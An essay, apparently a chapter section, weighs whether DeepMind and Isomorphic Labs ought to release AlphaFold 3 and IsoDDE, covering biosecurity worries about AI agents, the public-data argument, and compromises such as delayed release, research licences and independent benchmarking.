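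By 2026 the concern had shifted towards AI agents, general-purpose systems that can plan long tasks and use other software to complete them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that DeepMind has worked with. It focuses on tools that help to design or engineer biological material, especially when an agent operates them, and leaves out many analytic tools. In 2024 Curtis and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to help a knowledgeable attacker much, partly because GPT-4 had mostly repeated existing tutorials when researchers asked it to use Rosetta. That evidence is out of date because today's agents are far more capable. A structure predictor that was harmless when only a few specialists used it may need to be reassessed if an agent can combine it with design tools.

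The best argument for caution is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article from the global vaccine alliance Gavi, makes this point about biological models in general and calls for safeguards at several stages, from development to laboratory oversight. The argument is strongest for the first model with a new ability, and it is weak for AlphaFold 3 today because anyone can download Boltz-2 or Protenix, which predict most of the same things almost as well.

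IsoDDE may deserve more caution because it is meant for designing drugs as well as predicting structures. Isomorphic Labs did not cite biosecurity when it announced the engine in February 2026. In July, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) that they would make models and agents available to "trusted partners", and that Isomorphic had set up a unit to design treatments for governments and non-profits during outbreaks. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, DeepMind classes this wider access as "low-risk" restricted releases. Here, too, the same arrangement serves both purposes. The companies choose who gets access, and nobody else can tell how much of that choice is about safety.

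### Public data and private costs

The case for openness rests partly on who paid for the data. In its CASP14 slides, DeepMind (2020) described the databases behind AlphaFold 2 as "All publicly available data." The structures came from the Protein Data Bank. The American organisation that helps to run the archive has estimated that replacing its contents would cost about $20 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. Governments and charities paid for most of the original work. DeepMind has not published the cost of developing AlphaFold, but it was surely a small fraction of $20 billion.

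It is less clear that DeepMind owes anyone its model in return. Its use of the Protein Data Bank took nothing away from other scientists, who had the same data and did not get the same result. The archive's licence, which Google DeepMind lists in the AlphaFold 3 README, permits any use, including commercial use, and does not require users to release what they build or even to give credit. Drug companies have used the archive for decades and kept their compounds secret until they could patent them. If using public data created a duty to publish, they would have that duty too.

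DeepMind also gave a good deal back. Isomorphic Labs says more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database of AlphaFold structures. But that benefit came from AlphaFold 2. Academics have received much less from AlphaFold 3 and nothing they can use from IsoDDE.

Alphabet paid for the salaries, computing and failed experiments, and its investors expect a return. Without that prospect, it might have spent the money on something else. Academic groups at CASP13 had much of the necessary knowledge, as Mohammed AlQuraishi pointed out, but they did not combine it. A rule forcing companies to give away every model trained on public data would probably lead to fewer such models, or to more that companies keep secret.

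The public-data argument is stronger as a claim about journals. A laboratory that solves a protein's structure must deposit the atomic positions in the archive before a leading journal will publish the work, even if a competitor could use them the next day. DeepMind could train AlphaFold because thousands of laboratories had followed that rule. It seems fair to ask a company that publishes in the same journals to follow a similar one. This argument does not apply to IsoDDE, which Isomorphic never submitted to a journal and whose training data may include structures licensed from drug companies.

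Public funders could also attach conditions to new data, such as requiring anyone who trains a model on the data to release the weights. This would give funders some leverage over companies, but it would also complicate the work of academics who collaborate with industry. The conditions could not apply to structures already in the archive.

### Possible compromises

Structural biologists once had a similar compromise that allowed delayed release of data. Until 1998, *Nature* and *Science* let authors keep a structure's atomic positions private for up to a year after publication. DeepMind's delay in releasing AlphaFold 3's code was shorter, at six months.

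When a paper describes the method well, withholding the code protects a company's lead only until a well-funded competitor rebuilds the model, which took about four months for AlphaFold 3. A company that has published its method therefore loses little by releasing the code to academics soon afterwards.

Giving reviewers the code would have been the smallest concession for DeepMind, and *Nature*'s publisher already had a rule requiring it. A company may reasonably worry that reviewers are also competitors, as two of AlphaFold 2's were, but a private server would let them run the program without seeing the code or the weights. In a few weeks, reviewers could have tried the program on a dozen unpublished structures, though this could not have replaced wider testing like the Basel group's.

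Bryce Johnson, who also co-wrote the response by Curtis and colleagues, compares releasing code without weights, as with AlphaMissense, to handing over a recipe instead of a cake. Scientists can examine the method and, with enough effort, rebuild the model, but people with bad intentions can't use it straight away.

Releasing code without trained weights suits a model whose main danger is misuse by people with few resources much better than it suits a model like AlphaFold 3. Few academic groups can afford to train AlphaFold 3, so such a release would help Isomorphic's competitors and leave most academics with a program that can't make predictions.

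DeepMind chose a research-only licence for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, as universities had long done for their own programs. Such a licence protects a company's business and still lets academics test the model on anything they like. DeepMind could make its terms more useful by dropping the ban on training similar models, and by selling licences to companies, as it plans to do for its AlphaGenome predictions.

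Somebody also has to check the applications. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic group may be unable to run such a system, and might then release nothing. They want outside support for any group that has to control access, and Yassif told the National Academies workshop that government funders would have to pay much of the cost. Access could also become a favour. Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026) reports that Google will give a group of researchers direct access to its leading scientific tools, including AlphaFold 3. This is useful to the 200, but a scientist who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering test results.

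A company that will not release anything could still let outsiders measure how well its model works. CASP runs such tests every two years, and GSK privately tested Chai Discovery's designs. For a model like IsoDDE, an independent organisation could collect unpublished structures from several laboratories, send Isomorphic the sequences and compounds, score its predictions, and publish the results.

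The organisers would have to fix the number of random starts in advance and require the company to name the version it used. The hardest part would be getting enough compounds unlike anything in the public archive. Drug companies have the most suitable structures but would not want competitors to see their compounds, so they would probably donate structures from abandoned projects. Roche and Idorsia have already supplied structures to CASP.

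Such a test would show how accurate a model is but not how it works, so it would not help scientists who want to build on the method. It would be most useful for judging claims made to investors and the public. Journals could also require it of any paper whose authors keep the code private. Isomorphic has raised billions of dollars partly on the basis of its own figures, so it would risk an embarrassing result.
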